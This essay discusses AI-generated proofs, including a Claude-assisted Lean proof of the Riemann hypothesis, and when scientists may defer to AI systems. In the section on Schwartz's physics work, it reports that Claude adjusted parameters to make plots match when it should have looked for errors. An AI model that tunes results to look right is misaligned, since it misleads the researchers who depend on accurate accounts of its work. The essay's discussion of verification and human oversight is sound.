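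The proof also came with 166 pages of English, including about four pages on the physics and an 18-page outline. The flow is easy to picture, and Smithsonian Magazine (2026) describes it as a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches out like spaghetti, but specialists struggled to learn from the manuscript. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), James Maynard of Oxford said that it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research, said that the paper "is not written for humans", though it might advance the field after serious rewriting. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had hoped that insight into the problem would give mathematicians new tools for complicated flows, which a picture of a vortex does not provide.

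Buckmaster and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge had also been close to a solution. OpenAI's announcement started a dispute over credit, in which critics accused the company of bullying the two men, according to Understanding AI. On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of mathematics' highest honours, published a statement deploring "misaligned goals" between AI companies and mathematicians. OpenAI responded ten days later by setting up an independent group to help review and publicise new results. NPR notes that the group has no say in how fast OpenAI pursues them. On 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger result on the same problem, but a second announcement by Alpöge that day overshadowed it.

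### The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which starts as the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

This sum has a finite value only when the real part of s is above 1, but mathematicians can extend the function to every other complex number except 1. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann conjectured that, apart from known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, every zero has real part ½.

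The position of the zeros limits how irregularly the primes can be spread. There are 78,498 primes below one million, and the standard estimate gives about 78,628. If the hypothesis is true, the error in that estimate for primes up to x is less than √x ln x / (8π) for x above about 2,700. At one million, this limit is about 550.

Alpöge announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. He released a four-page note and, according to Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), 17,374,215 lines of Lean in 175,187 files. The proof also covers the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which makes a similar claim about a larger family of functions called Dirichlet L-functions.

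Alpöge used a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis that was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project that added it. In this statement, if ζ(s) = 0, and s is neither 1 nor one of the trivial zeros (the negative even integers), then the real part of s is ½. The zeta function is infinite at 1, but Lean requires a function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns it a value there and the statement excludes that point. Using this statement made it much harder for Alpöge to prove something easier by mistake.

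On 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in a joint statement, which IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想* (2026) reprints. They applied four tests from a blog post of 12 November:

- The statement is right. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
- The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof.
- The code proves that statement. Two independent tools compared its theorem with a new file that imports only Mathlib.
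- The proof is valid. Several checkers accepted the exported version, which malicious code in the original files could not affect. Two of them also carry a formal guarantee against accepting an invalid argument, as long as set theory itself is sound.

Andrew Sutherland of MIT, who ran many of these checks, found that the proof relies only on the three standard axioms. One checker accepted the proof in 3 minutes and 15 seconds. The theorem now seems very unlikely to turn out to be unproved.

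But nobody could explain the proof, including Alpöge. He admits in his note, quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), that he presented a complete argument before he had mastered the mathematics around it. Brian Conrad of Stanford called this "frankly completely outrageous". Andrew Granville of the Université de Montréal called the release "garbled" and said Alpöge should have prepared a readable account first, as The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* reports.

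Anthropic had been more patient in August, when an attempt on the hypothesis produced a partial result about the zeros. Anthropic says Alpöge and a colleague, Ralph Furman, examined Claude's work to understand how it related to earlier research. That result was presumably far smaller, and examining 17 million lines as carefully might have taken months.

### The idea behind the proof

In passages of his note quoted by thezvi in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge calls the proof a descendant of an argument by Sergei Stepanov, who in 1969 gave a new proof of a simpler version of the hypothesis. For elliptic curves, the simpler version means that the size of aₚ, the number behind the murmurations, is never more than 2√p. For example, the curve y² + y = x³ − x has a₁₁ = −5, which is within the limit of about 6.6.

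Stepanov's method is to build a polynomial that is zero at every solution modulo p, with multiplicity m, which roughly means that its first m − 1 derivatives are zero there too. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, counted with multiplicity, so N solutions require

mN ≤ D.

One can keep the degree down to roughly mp + Cp, where C depends on the type of curve. Dividing by m gives N ≤ p + Cp/m. The construction works for m up to about √p, where the bound becomes p + C√p. A similar argument gives a lower bound.

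Whole numbers have no derivatives, so they have no obvious multiplicity. Alpöge's chain of transformations replaces multiplicity with theta lifts, which turn one kind of highly symmetric function into another. For the primes up to X, Claude suggested a chain of length √X, which corresponds to the multiplicity of about √p in Stepanov's method.

Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has since published a 15-step account of the basic argument. According to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, the argument connects primes with elliptic curves and theta functions, and one central idea is to construct objects whose high divisibility conflicts with a limit on their size. For example, a whole number divisible by 1,000 is either 0 or at least 1,000 in size. This resembles Stepanov's step, with divisibility in place of zeros and size in place of degree. The conflict leads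 to the exponent ½.

An expert could not yet rebuild the proof from this outline. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) describes a 265-page version that Rubinstein wrote with help from Claude and two other AI tools. Several of its intermediate results still lack a readable proof.

### How far the explanation had got by December

On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic released two much shorter Lean proofs of the same results, which also passed independent checks. Claude wrote all the code and documentation, while people provided direction and suggestions.

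| Version | Date | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Alpöge's Lean proof | 20 November | 17.4 million lines |
| Sernau's readable Lean proof | 25 November | about 300,000 lines |
| Sernau's compact Lean proof | 25 November | about 76,000 lines |
| Rubinstein's account, second version | 22 November | 265 pages, incomplete |
| Bartosz Naskręcki's account | by 1 December | 1,155 pages |
| Account by the rh-lean-roadmap project | by 1 December | 1,687 pages |

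IT之家's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* reports that the final argument needed only 6.6% of the original code. The rest built tools, including established theories that nobody had yet put into Lean. Volunteers tried to shrink the proof by deleting unused code, but they removed at most 8%, and their version never compiled.

Sernau instead replaced each defined term with its full definition, which turned the proof into one long chain and exposed repetition across files. He simplified the chain, then packed it into definitions again. Some parts needed new arguments, including one that removed everything to do with Vandiver's conjecture, an open problem in number theory.

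The prose accounts are harder to trust than the code, because Lean does not check them. AI did much of the writing, and Root.cz says that nobody has completed an independent human review. An account could describe a simple, appealing idea that the proof does not use, and every checker would still accept the code.

It is also unclear how long a good account needs to be. News outlets repeated Alpöge's figure of 250,000 pages until he said it was a joke. Abhishek Saha of Queen Mary University of London told WIRED that mathematicians could probably shorten the proof to under 10,000 pages, and perhaps under 1,000.

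As of early December, the theorem has very strong formal verification, a partial explanation and no finished paper that people have checked. The Clay Institute has not decided whether to award the prize. Its president, Martin Bridson, says in IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the rules predate AI.

Alessandro Masullo's proof is in nearly the opposite state. Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, had worked without AI for almost 12 years on a proof for a wider family, the Hecke functions. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted the 940-page draft on his blog. Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* reports that Masullo said the draft was not fit for submission. Conrad, who had supervised Masullo's doctorate, called it credible and without major gaps.

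About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they found with the help of AI models. Rzeczpospolita's *Pracował nad dowodem niemal 12 lat i planował jeszcze rok* notes that on page 522 Masullo had left himself a reminder to state and prove the main theorems about the zeros. The problems remain unresolved, so Masullo's draft is unverified. If it can be repaired, it will still be valuable, because it takes a completely different approach and might explain things that Alpöge's proof does not.

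### Logical proof and intelligible proof

The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026) distinguish between logical and intelligible proofs. A logical proof is one that a machine can check without understanding it. An intelligible proof gives people ideas that they can grasp, explain to other experts, connect with what they know and use again. Logical proofs were normally intelligible too, because nobody could write an enormous one without first grasping why the theorem was true. AI systems can now produce logical proofs that are not intelligible. De Toffoli and Duede therefore say that OpenAI has provided an answer to the Navier–Stokes question but perhaps not a solution.

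Mathematicians consider insight without a complete proof as serious a failing as a proof without understanding. In 1993, Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn complained that William Thurston had presented a great insight about three-dimensional spaces without sufficiently complete proofs. They warned that this could be "a roadblock rather than an inspiration", since other people could neither rely on the theorem nor get credit for proving it.

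Thurston replied in a 1994 essay, *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*, that mathematicians exist to advance human understanding and that theorems are only part of this. He listed many ways to think about a derivative, such as the slope of a graph, a rate of change or the best straight-line approximation. Lean can prove such descriptions equivalent, but different ones help people with different problems.

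Thurston also described how other mathematicians left the study of foliations, which divide a space into layers, after he quickly proved a series of theorems about them. Plenty remained to be done, and he concluded that these mathematicians had wanted his way of thinking more than another list of results. His theorems were true and people could read the proofs, but that may not be enough to keep mathematicians working in a field.

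David Bessis calls the reward system behind this problem the "theorem economy." Mathematicians earn jobs and reputations by proving theorems, and get less credit for the definitions and explanations that make theorems useful. This worked well enough when anyone who proved a hard theorem had to develop some understanding to do it. Terence Tao makes a similar point when he compares AI proofs to machines at the gym that lift the weights for you, so that you get no stronger.

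Tao uses the term "proof digestion" for the remaining work of reorganising, simplifying and connecting a proof after people know that it is correct. The Riemann case includes a good example from long before AI. André Weil proved the simpler version of the hypothesis in the 1940s with heavy new machinery. Stepanov later found a far more elementary argument, and in the 1970s Enrico Bombieri reduced the general case to a few pages. This work added very little in new theorems, because Weil had already settled the question, but Alpöge traces his proof to Stepanov's argument.

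### The case for verifying first

There is a good case for publishing a verified proof before anyone understands it. Other people can use the theorem immediately. In 1976, Gary Miller described a fast test for whether a number is prime, but its guarantee depended on the generalised Riemann hypothesis. In a later form, the test tries every base up to 2(ln n)², or about 106,000 bases for a 100-digit number. The guarantee now holds, and a programmer does not need to know why. (The practical gain is modest, because other tests with proven guarantees already existed.)

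Anyone who uses the theorem still has to read its statement carefully. In 1967, Christopher Hooley proved, assuming a form of the hypothesis, that for infinitely many primes p the decimal expansion of 1/p repeats only after p − 1 digits, the maximum possible. But his proof needs the hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions of certain number fields, which Alpöge's theorem does not cover, so his result remains conditional.

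Mathematicians have also long used theorems whose proofs hardly anyone fully understands. The original proof of the classification of finite simple groups fills thousands of pages, and few people have ever mastered all of it. De Toffoli and Duede's claim that an unintelligible proof does not "really" solve a problem therefore depends on a demanding definition of solving. Intelligibility is also a matter of degree and can increase over time, so a proof that nobody understands at first may become clear within months.

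Formalisation can even help people understand a proof. Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist, asked for a formal check of one of his theorems because he still had small doubts about the proof. Lean FRO (2026), the non-profit that develops Lean, reports that Johan Commelin's team verified it with only minor corrections. The team also simplified the proof without fully understanding it, because they could check in Lean at once whether each change still worked. Sernau and Claude had the same immediate feedback, on a larger scale.

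The Riemann proof therefore supports the view that digestion can follow quickly and that AI can do much of it. The code shrank by more than 99% in five days, but nobody has yet measured how much better people understand the argument. The proof also received exceptional attention because it is the most famous in mathematics. In October, OpenAI released 706 significant results at once, by Understanding AI's count. If each took one specialist a week to digest, digesting them all would take about 14 years of work. OpenAI has warned that the results without a Lean proof could contain errors, so some of that time would go on checking.

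### Extracting concepts from a verified archive

To get new concepts out of this code, mathematicians would first need to find parts that are useful outside the original proof. A blueprint helps with this. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes it as a map of every formal statement in a proof and how the statements depend on one another. A lemma (a smaller result that helps to prove a larger one) is a good candidate if many otherwise unrelated parts of the map rely on it. If the same 200-line argument appears in 30 places, writing it out each time takes 6,000 lines, while proving it once as a lemma and citing it 30 times takes about 230.

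Many of these lemmas will already be known, because most of Alpöge's code builds tools and many of those tools are established mathematics. The most heavily used lemma could easily come from a textbook. Researchers would need to compare candidates with the literature, much as the AlphaZero study removed concepts already found in grandmasters' games.

The next step is to look for definitions that make the proof shorter. If a definition takes 20 lines and saves 3 lines in each of 500 places, it saves a net 1,480 lines. Sernau's method did something like this when it removed the old definitions and compressed the proof again. But length is an imperfect measure of a good concept. His team's readable version is four times as long as its compact one, which suggests that the shortest proof was not the easiest to follow. A program rewarded only for saving lines may find tricks that teach people very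 little.

Comparing different proofs would help to separate the essential ideas from accidents of how Claude worked. Sernau completely removed Vandiver's conjecture, which anyone studying the original archive for concepts might have thought was important to the Riemann hypothesis. The chain of theta lifts would be a much stronger candidate for an essential idea if it kept reappearing in versions that other people and models wrote independently.

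A concept then has to work on problems it was not designed for, as the natural slope did when it led to a theorem about knots. Axiom Math has begun to test how widely Alpöge's method applies. On 29 November, it announced an extension to the Dedekind zeta functions of two types of number field. An independent check the next day confirmed that the code compiles, but the code relies on three extra axioms, which Axiom had declared. These are meant to express published theorems that the code does not prove. Root.cz reports that people still have to confirm that the axioms match those theorems exactly, because a small mistake in one could make the whole extension worthless.

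Even a confirmed extension would only show that the method works on closely related functions. In a harder test, one group of mathematicians would get the new definition and its main lemmas, and another would get only the statement of the Riemann hypothesis as a proven theorem. Both groups would then try the same unsolved problems in other areas. Because the theorem is useful by itself, the second group is needed for comparison, and any advantage the first group had would have to come from the concept.

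Alpöge's work may already be an informal example. As thezvi notes, his timeline runs from OpenAI's announcement of a "Stepanov determinant" on 6 October to the generalised Riemann hypothesis on 16 November. Alpöge says he combined two ideas from a simpler setting, one of which was already new and shocking. If that idea was OpenAI's determinant, an expert took an idea from one AI company's system and used another company's model to turn it into a much larger result in less than six weeks.

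## When scientists may defer to an AI system, and about what

Mathematicians can now use the Riemann hypothesis as a theorem, although none of them can fully explain its proof. They are relying on proof checkers. Epistemic deference means accepting a claim, a category or a judgement of importance because a source gives it, without being able to check the reasons. A biologist working with an AI system could defer to it about any of these:

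- Truth: she accepts the structure that a model predicts for a protein.
- Categories: she sorts the cells in a tissue into the types that a model proposes.
- Importance: she studies the 20 enzymes on a model's shortlist and never looks at the other 200,000.

False claims are the easiest mistakes to catch because someone can test them. A poor category can pass many tests, since scientists use it to design the tests and interpret the results. William Farr's law relating cholera deaths to elevation, for example, held up in a second epidemic. If a model omits a good question from its list, nobody collects the evidence that would reveal the omission.

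### Scientists already rely on people they cannot check

Deference is normal in science. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) argues that if person B has good reasons to believe that person A has good reasons to believe a claim, then B also has good reasons to believe it, even without A's evidence. B's reasons are unusual because they concern A's training and research rather than the claim itself. Learning about A does not strengthen the case for the claim, and any chain of deference has to end with someone who has the evidence.

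Someone who relies on an expert may be unable to repeat the expert's research, judge it or even understand it. Hardwig still considers that person's belief rational. Otherwise, he argues, people's beliefs would become less rational as their society learned more, since each person could check a smaller share of what they believed. He concludes that thinking for oneself is sometimes irrational. For example, a patient who reads up on an illness and diagnoses himself will usually do worse than even a mediocre doctor.

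Experts also have to rely on others within their own fields. Hardwig's main example is a 1983 particle physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and five groups then measured 300,000 interesting events to isolate 47 that involved charmed particles. Many of the authors could not have said how the team arrived at a given number in the paper. All of them were experimentalists, so none could have made the changes to theory that the result might require.

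Hardwig offers two ways to describe this. Either a person can know something "vicariously", without having the evidence or fully understanding it, or only the group knows it. He finds the second easier to accept because it preserves the old idea that knowing something requires understanding it. On the first view, a scientist might know something through an AI system. On the second, some member of the group must hold the understanding, so it matters whether an AI system can be a member.

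### What is different about an AI system

The philosopher Eamon Duede argues that belief in the reliability of deep learning cannot be reduced to trust in instruments or trust in experts. People trust a thermometer partly because somebody knows why the liquid rises, and they trust a doctor partly because other doctors trained and examined her. Neither reason applies neatly to a large neural network.

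An AI system's track record can be better documented than any person's, because researchers can give the system thousands of test questions in a day. But companies replace their models every few months, so much of the record covers systems that people no longer use.

Current AI systems are less accountable than human scientists. Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, point out that these systems stake no reputation on their claims and that a scientific community cannot sanction them as it sanctions its members. The community can only hold their developers to account. Heidari and Mohseni accept that this could change, and that it would then be hard to deny AI systems membership in the community.

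Hardwig's argument makes the problem more serious. He says a layman has good reason to refuse to defer if the expert has an interest in the outcome, is lying, won't admit a mistake or is covering for colleagues. He adds that these reasons matter less among peers, who can test each other's arguments and will find out who is biased or dishonest. If no person can follow an AI system's reasoning, the system has no human peers, and every scientist is in the layman's position.

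A second AI system's agreement is weaker evidence if both systems were trained on the same texts. Suppose that three systems each answer 5% of yes-or-no questions wrongly. If their errors are unrelated, all three will be wrong on about 1 question in 8,000. If they learned from the same texts and make exactly the same mistakes, all three will be wrong on 1 in 20. A scientist can't tell from three matching answers whether the systems' errors are unrelated or shared.

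In some ways, scientists have better access to a language model's reasons than to a human expert's, because the model will answer questions for as long as they ask and show all the code it writes. But its explanation may not describe what produced the answer. For example, Gemma learned a new word that meant using "like" a lot, then gave "single" as a synonym. People also invent reasons after the fact, so the difference is one of degree.

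### The argument for deference, premise by premise

The argument for deferring to an AI system has three premises:

- The system is more reliable than people on the question at hand.
- People can know this without understanding how it reaches its answers.
- Reliability is all that a claim needs.

If all three are true, scientists should accept what the system tells them.

The claim of greater reliability is often true on average, but averages can mislead. Suppose an AI system answers 95% of yes-or-no questions correctly, experts answer 90% correctly, and their errors are unrelated. Out of 1,000 questions, the results would be:

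| | Experts right | Experts wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI system right | 855 | 95 |
| AI system wrong | 45 | 5 |

If an AI system answers 95% of 1,000 yes-or-no questions correctly, experts answer 90% correctly, and their errors are independent, they will agree on 860 questions. Deferring to the system makes no difference on those. The system is right on 95 of the other 140, or 68%, so experts should still prefer its answer when they disagree, but with 68% confidence rather than 95%. A discovery that surprises experts is always one of these disagreements. If the system's accuracy drops to 85% on unfamiliar questions while the experts' stays at 90%, it will be right in only 39% of disagreements, and experts should trust their own answers.

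People can know a system is reliable without understanding it when they can check its answers some other way. Biologists can compare a predicted protein structure with a measured one, and a proof checker works the same way whatever the source of the proof. Both checks need a standard that doesn't depend on the system. They also need enough cases, since a system that makes no mistakes in 50 checked answers could still be wrong about 6% of the time.

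Heidari and Mohseni add that past accuracy does not guarantee accuracy in a new domain, or show that a system is pursuing people's goals. Confirming either requires a check that doesn't rely entirely on the systems being checked. They argue that, for now, such a check needs people who understand the subject.

According to Heidari and Mohseni, the philosopher Ortmann argued in 2025 that relying on AI requires only established reliability. They reply that reliability may be enough for knowledge, but that science also aims at understanding. Ortmann seems right about people who just want to use a result. A programmer who tests whether numbers are prime, for example, needs the theorem but not its proof. But a scientist who wants to extend a result, or to know when it will fail, usually needs more than reliability.

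Even if all three premises are true, they justify deferring to an AI system only on questions of truth. Reliability is the share of a system's answers that are right, and a choice of categories isn't right or wrong in that way. Even a system that predicted every measurement perfectly might not settle whether two cells belong to the same type, because that depends on what biologists want to use the types for.

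### Finding a hypothesis and justifying it

Some uses of an opaque model need very little trust. Duede separates using a model to find a hypothesis from using it to justify one. If researchers use a model to decide where to look and then establish the result by other means, it doesn't matter that nobody can explain the model. But when the model's output is itself the finding, or the basis for a decision such as a diagnosis, people need to know why they should believe it.

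One of his examples is the theorem about knots and their natural slope, and another concerns earthquakes. In 2018, researchers trained a neural network to predict where aftershocks would follow a large earthquake. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.85, compared with 0.583 for the best existing theory, which showed that the theory was missing something. The researchers then compared the network's predictions with known physical quantities and found that three quantities geophysicists had not considered relevant explained nearly all of the variation in the predictions. An improved theory based on those quantities has to succeed as physics, however the network worked internally. Arnaud Mignan and Marco Broccardo showed in 2019 that a model with only two adjustable parameters could match the network's accuracy. The network therefore seemed unnecessary, but the three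 quantities were still a useful clue to the physics.

The same model can be used in both ways. When Goodfire used the Pleiades classifier to learn that the length of DNA fragments might reveal Alzheimer's disease, a misleading result would have wasted some research time. Such a result could harm patients if a clinic used Pleiades to diagnose them.

Duede's distinction works less well for judgements of importance. When Claude cut 3,500 candidate enzymes to 20, it was helping to find hypotheses, and biologists could check what it recommended. But nobody checked the enzymes it rejected, so Claude's judgement on those was final, even though no one treated it as a scientific claim.

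### Why chess players trust their engines

Chess shows how far people can trust a system without understanding it. In 2005, two amateurs using three ordinary computers won a tournament against both grandmasters and supercomputers. By 2017, AlphaZero was so strong that a human partner added nothing. Asimov Press' *The Legibility Problem* recounts that the World Computer Chess Championship's organisers ended it in 2024 because making unbeatable programs stronger no longer had research value. Grandmasters now play better because they study moves they can't fully explain.

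The essay predicts a similar course in science, where most groups still use AI to confirm or extend their own hypotheses. The "legibility problem" is the risk that people won't be able to understand what AI systems discover. Discoveries could then go unused, because doctors, regulators and engineers can't act on results they can't interpret.

But engines earned their authority in games with fixed rules and a clear score. Asimov Press acknowledges that an engine can't change how the pieces move, whereas a scientific AI system could change the concepts that scientists use. This difference weakens the analogy more than the essay suggests, because a new concept can change what counts as a right answer. Suppose that biologists have labelled 1,000 cells as one type, and a model splits them into two. The split would count as an error on a benchmark built on the old labels, even if it was the best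 idea in the study, and as a success on one built on the new labels, even if it was useless.

Scientists can measure some outcomes whichever concepts they use, such as whether a patient survives or a battery holds its charge. An AI system could earn trust by repeatedly improving such outcomes, but this evidence arrives slowly and doesn't show which part of the system's thinking led to the improvement. For example, towns that moved away from the river because of Farr's law would have had fewer cholera deaths, and people would have taken this as support for the theory that foul air caused the disease, when the actual cause was contaminated water.

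Asimov Press proposes new institutions to keep AI discoveries usable, including forums where people could store and question AI-generated findings on a much larger scale than today's preprint servers or the protein database UniProt. It also calls for AI systems that specialise in explaining discoveries instead of making them, and for a "translation layer" to help people cope with new concepts.

These ideas are sensible, but scientists would have to trust the translator too. A fluent translation could replace a strange concept with a familiar one that is nearly the same. A blind test like the one for chess concepts could catch this if it included cases where the two concepts give different answers.

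### Thirty-six manuscripts in eighteen fields

The Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz supervised Claude through a long calculation, which he describes in *Vibe physics* (Schwartz, 2026). He reports that the project took two weeks instead of the usual year and went through more than 110 drafts. He could judge the work because he knew the physics. He caught Claude adjusting parameters to make plots match when it should have looked for the errors, and he concluded that expertise in the field was essential for evaluating its accuracy. He has since tried working with Claude far outside his own expertise.

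Schwartz then looked for problems better suited to Claude. He described the results in a guest post for Anthropic on 1 October 2026, NDTV Profit reports. He had built BootLoops, an open-source toolkit that helps Claude do exact calculations, starting with 30 difficult integrals from particle physics, 15 of which nobody had calculated before. Similar equations appear in many sciences, so Schwartz and Claude applied the toolkit elsewhere and produced 36 manuscripts in 18 fields within three months. One models the life histories of forest trees, and another analyses 5.7 billion pairs of human genetic mutations.

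Schwartz says Claude's results were often technically correct but scientifically unremarkable. He showed one to an ecologist, who expected colleagues to be unimpressed by it and then helped turn it into a better model. UA.News' *BootLoops helped prepare 36 scientific preprints* reports his explanation that a language model can identify what it can calculate, but not always which questions matter to a field. The toolkit also tends to rely on older, frequently cited research.

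Schwartz admits that he can judge Claude's claims in physics but tends simply to agree with them in unfamiliar fields. Suppose that 80% of Claude's claims are correct in both physics and ecology. If Schwartz accepts 95% of the correct physics claims and 30% of the wrong ones, a physics claim he accepts has a 93% chance of being correct. If he accepts every ecology claim, the chance stays at 80%. But readers who see a Harvard professor's name on both manuscripts may trust them equally.

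His remedy was to work with experts in the other fields, which is what Hardwig recommends to a layman who cannot judge for himself. The evolutionary biologist Scott Edwards worked with him on a calculation showing that two possible patterns of relationship among humans and other apes have exactly the same probability. A mathematician could check this without knowing much about apes. Another manuscript is harder to classify. It calculates "optimal" thresholds for rating health insurance plans in Medicare, the US public insurance scheme mainly for older people, and its authors estimate that these thresholds could have saved taxpayers about $1 billion in 2025–2027. Even if the calculation is perfect, deciding what the ratings should reward is a political choice.

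Schwartz is a visiting researcher at Anthropic, so he has some interest in Claude's success. If anything, his admissions are more credible because they run against this interest. The number of manuscripts is a poor measure of their value, and a count of results that specialists went on to use would be much more informative. NDTV Profit's *If Claude Can Do The Technical Work, What Should Scientists Learn?* reports his advice to inspect the plots yourself, question the conclusions, supply the scientific taste, and push the model beyond its first answer. Someone new to a field can inspect plots fairly well, but supplying taste is much harder because it usually comes from years in the field.

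Expertise may also allow people to delegate more. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 programming sessions and finds that people made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of those about how to do it. The more people knew about the subject, the more work Claude did per instruction. The study covers programming rather than science, but Schwartz's experience fits this pattern.

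### A two-part test for delegation

Schwartz's advice depends on Claude's current weaknesses, so better models could make it obsolete. Heidari, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, and Mohseni, a philosopher there, try to avoid this problem by assuming that AI is already more accurate, less biased and more efficient than people at the core tasks of science. They then ask what people should still do.

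Their answer starts from the view that one indispensable aim of science is durable, collective human understanding, which people pursue for human ends. "Collective" means that people must grasp everything between them, though no single person has to. "Durable" means that each generation passes the ability to understand on to the next. They derive a two-part test from this aim.

Scientists should delegate a task only if their community can still independently understand, defend and contest the resulting claims, and will keep the skills to do so. Its members need to be able to explain a claim and its limits, challenge it and reject it if necessary, and continue the work without depending wholly on one AI system. Heidari and Mohseni expect heavy reliance on AI to erode the last two abilities most easily.

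People who can be held accountable should decide which questions matter and what findings mean for people's goals. The public, its institutions and the communities that research affects should have authority over the goals, priorities and uses of research, and researchers should have authority over hypotheses, methods and interpretations. These areas of authority overlap, for example when people decide how much evidence is enough before approving something dangerous.

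Under this test, depending on a colleague is different from depending on an opaque machine. In Hardwig's physics experiment, somebody in the group understood each step, and others could question that person. If an AI system takes over a step and nobody understands it, the community has no such person to question.

A harder objection to the part about direction is that an AI system that knew exactly what people valued could choose the questions for them. Heidari and Mohseni compare this to an election. Even if a machine could predict the result with certainty, announcing the winner would not replace the vote, because the winner's authority comes from people having deliberated and voted. The comparison is persuasive for choices such as how much to spend on cancer research, but less so for which experiment would best advance a field. A system could build up a record of picking experiments that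 other scientists later found useful, and researchers could reasonably give that record some weight.

Nobody can see whether a researcher chose a hypothesis or just accepted the one an AI system ranked first. Heidari and Mohseni therefore focus on what other people can check. A named person should be responsible for each research question and conclusion, give reasons for it, and have real authority to reject the AI's proposal. Examiners and reviewers should find out whether researchers can defend their work without AI.

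Heidari discloses that Claude suggested the wording of the test and of the definition of understanding behind it, and that she adopted the suggestions with minor changes. She wrote the thesis and the first recommendations without AI. Under the standard that she and Mohseni propose, using Claude's wording is acceptable as long as they can defend every claim. The case also shows how hard it is to tell whether a person has adopted a vocabulary on its merits or because a fluent source offered it.

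### Cell types, variables and a lemma

Labelling cell types involves defining the types and assigning cells to them, and whether scientists may defer to an AI system differs between the two tasks. Once biologists have defined the types, each assignment is either right or wrong, and an AI system can assign a million cells. Biologists can check a sample against genes that mark each type, and students can label some cells by hand to keep the skill. The sample has to include enough cells of every type, because a system that mislabels all of a rare type making up 1% of the tissue could still label 99% of the cells correctly.

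Deciding which cell types exist is a question of categories. An AI system may propose a new type, but under the test biologists should adopt it only when they can say what distinguishes it and what observation would count against it. They also have to decide what the type is for, because someone who wants to predict how cells respond to a drug might draw the boundaries differently from someone who wants to trace how an embryo develops. The fact that a model separated the cells does not establish what distinguishes the type or what it is for.

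Deferring to an AI system about which variables to record in an experiment is riskier, because an experiment can't reveal the effect of something that nobody recorded. For example, England's Register Office learned far more about cholera once it asked the water companies where they drew their supply. Getting suggestions from an AI system takes very little effort, and adding a variable it suggests is a low-risk use of an opaque model. Leaving one out because the system rates it as unimportant is much more dangerous, since researchers can't detect the mistake from the data they collect.

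Heidari and Mohseni say that researchers should adopt a method only when they understand it well enough to judge whether it fits the problem. The four variables that a network extracted from films of a double pendulum would fail this requirement, since nobody could interpret two of them. Physicists could still use the variables to make predictions and study them to work out what they mean, but they should not design their next experiment around these variables without another reason.

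The machine-checked lemma shows a problem with the test. Suppose a mathematician needs a lemma, and an AI system supplies one with a Lean proof that nobody has read. She must understand the statement, since the checker can't verify that it means what she intends. Under a literal reading of the test, she also can't delegate the proof, because nobody could defend it except by pointing to the checker.

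But Heidari and Mohseni also distinguish verified findings from understood ones, and let people use both. An author who relies on a finding that nobody understands should say so, and funders should pay for explaining it. The two positions are consistent only if the test determines which findings count as understood, not which ones people may use. Heidari and Mohseni say this when they answer the objection about delayed treatments, but they could have included it in the test.

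On this reading, the mathematician may use the lemma and label it. She loses little understanding if the lemma is a routine estimate, but if it contains the main idea of her paper, she has a theorem and no explanation of why it is true. Heidari and Mohseni compare this case with the four-colour theorem, which Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved in the 1970s by using a computer to check more cases than anyone could read. Mathematicians came to accept that proof partly because people had designed the strategy and understood the program that checked the cases. An AI-generated proof may have no strategy that anybody understands.

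### Treatments that cannot wait

Heidari and Mohseni take seriously the objection that this test would delay treatments that could save lives. Their best reply is that the test does not govern what doctors may prescribe. If clinical trials show that an AI-discovered drug works, patients can have it while researchers look for the reason. Doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century before anyone fully understood it, and they still use lithium and metformin without fully understanding how they work. Heidari and Mohseni also argue that people who use what nobody understands lose some of their ability to foresee and correct its effects. The deaths from heart drugs that suppressed extra beats show that this danger is real.

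These replies don't help when the research itself has to be fast, as in an epidemic. Heidari and Mohseni propose an urgent-need track, in which researchers could hand the investigation and even its interpretation to AI. They set four conditions: the stakes are exceptional, the people affected or their representatives decide democratically to allow it, researchers disclose it, and the results get priority for later explanation. People would still decide what to pursue. The democratic decision is the weak point, because a parliamentary debate could take longer than the research. It would be better to agree the rules in advance, as lawmakers have done for the emergency use of medicines.

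Understanding a drug also need not come before testing it. If trials and review take ten years, biologists can study the mechanism during that time without delaying the drug. This research may even speed up development, since BRAF blockers became useful against bowel cancer only after researchers understood how the tumours resisted them.

Explanation also takes money and people. Heidari and Mohseni concede that a laboratory that spends a year explaining a drug that already works can't spend that year looking for another one. They would first explain findings whose failure would be damaging or hard to reverse, and those on which many others depend. A drug that healthy people take for decades would therefore come well before a cream for a mild rash.

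## What reliance on AI does to scientists' understanding and to the range of research

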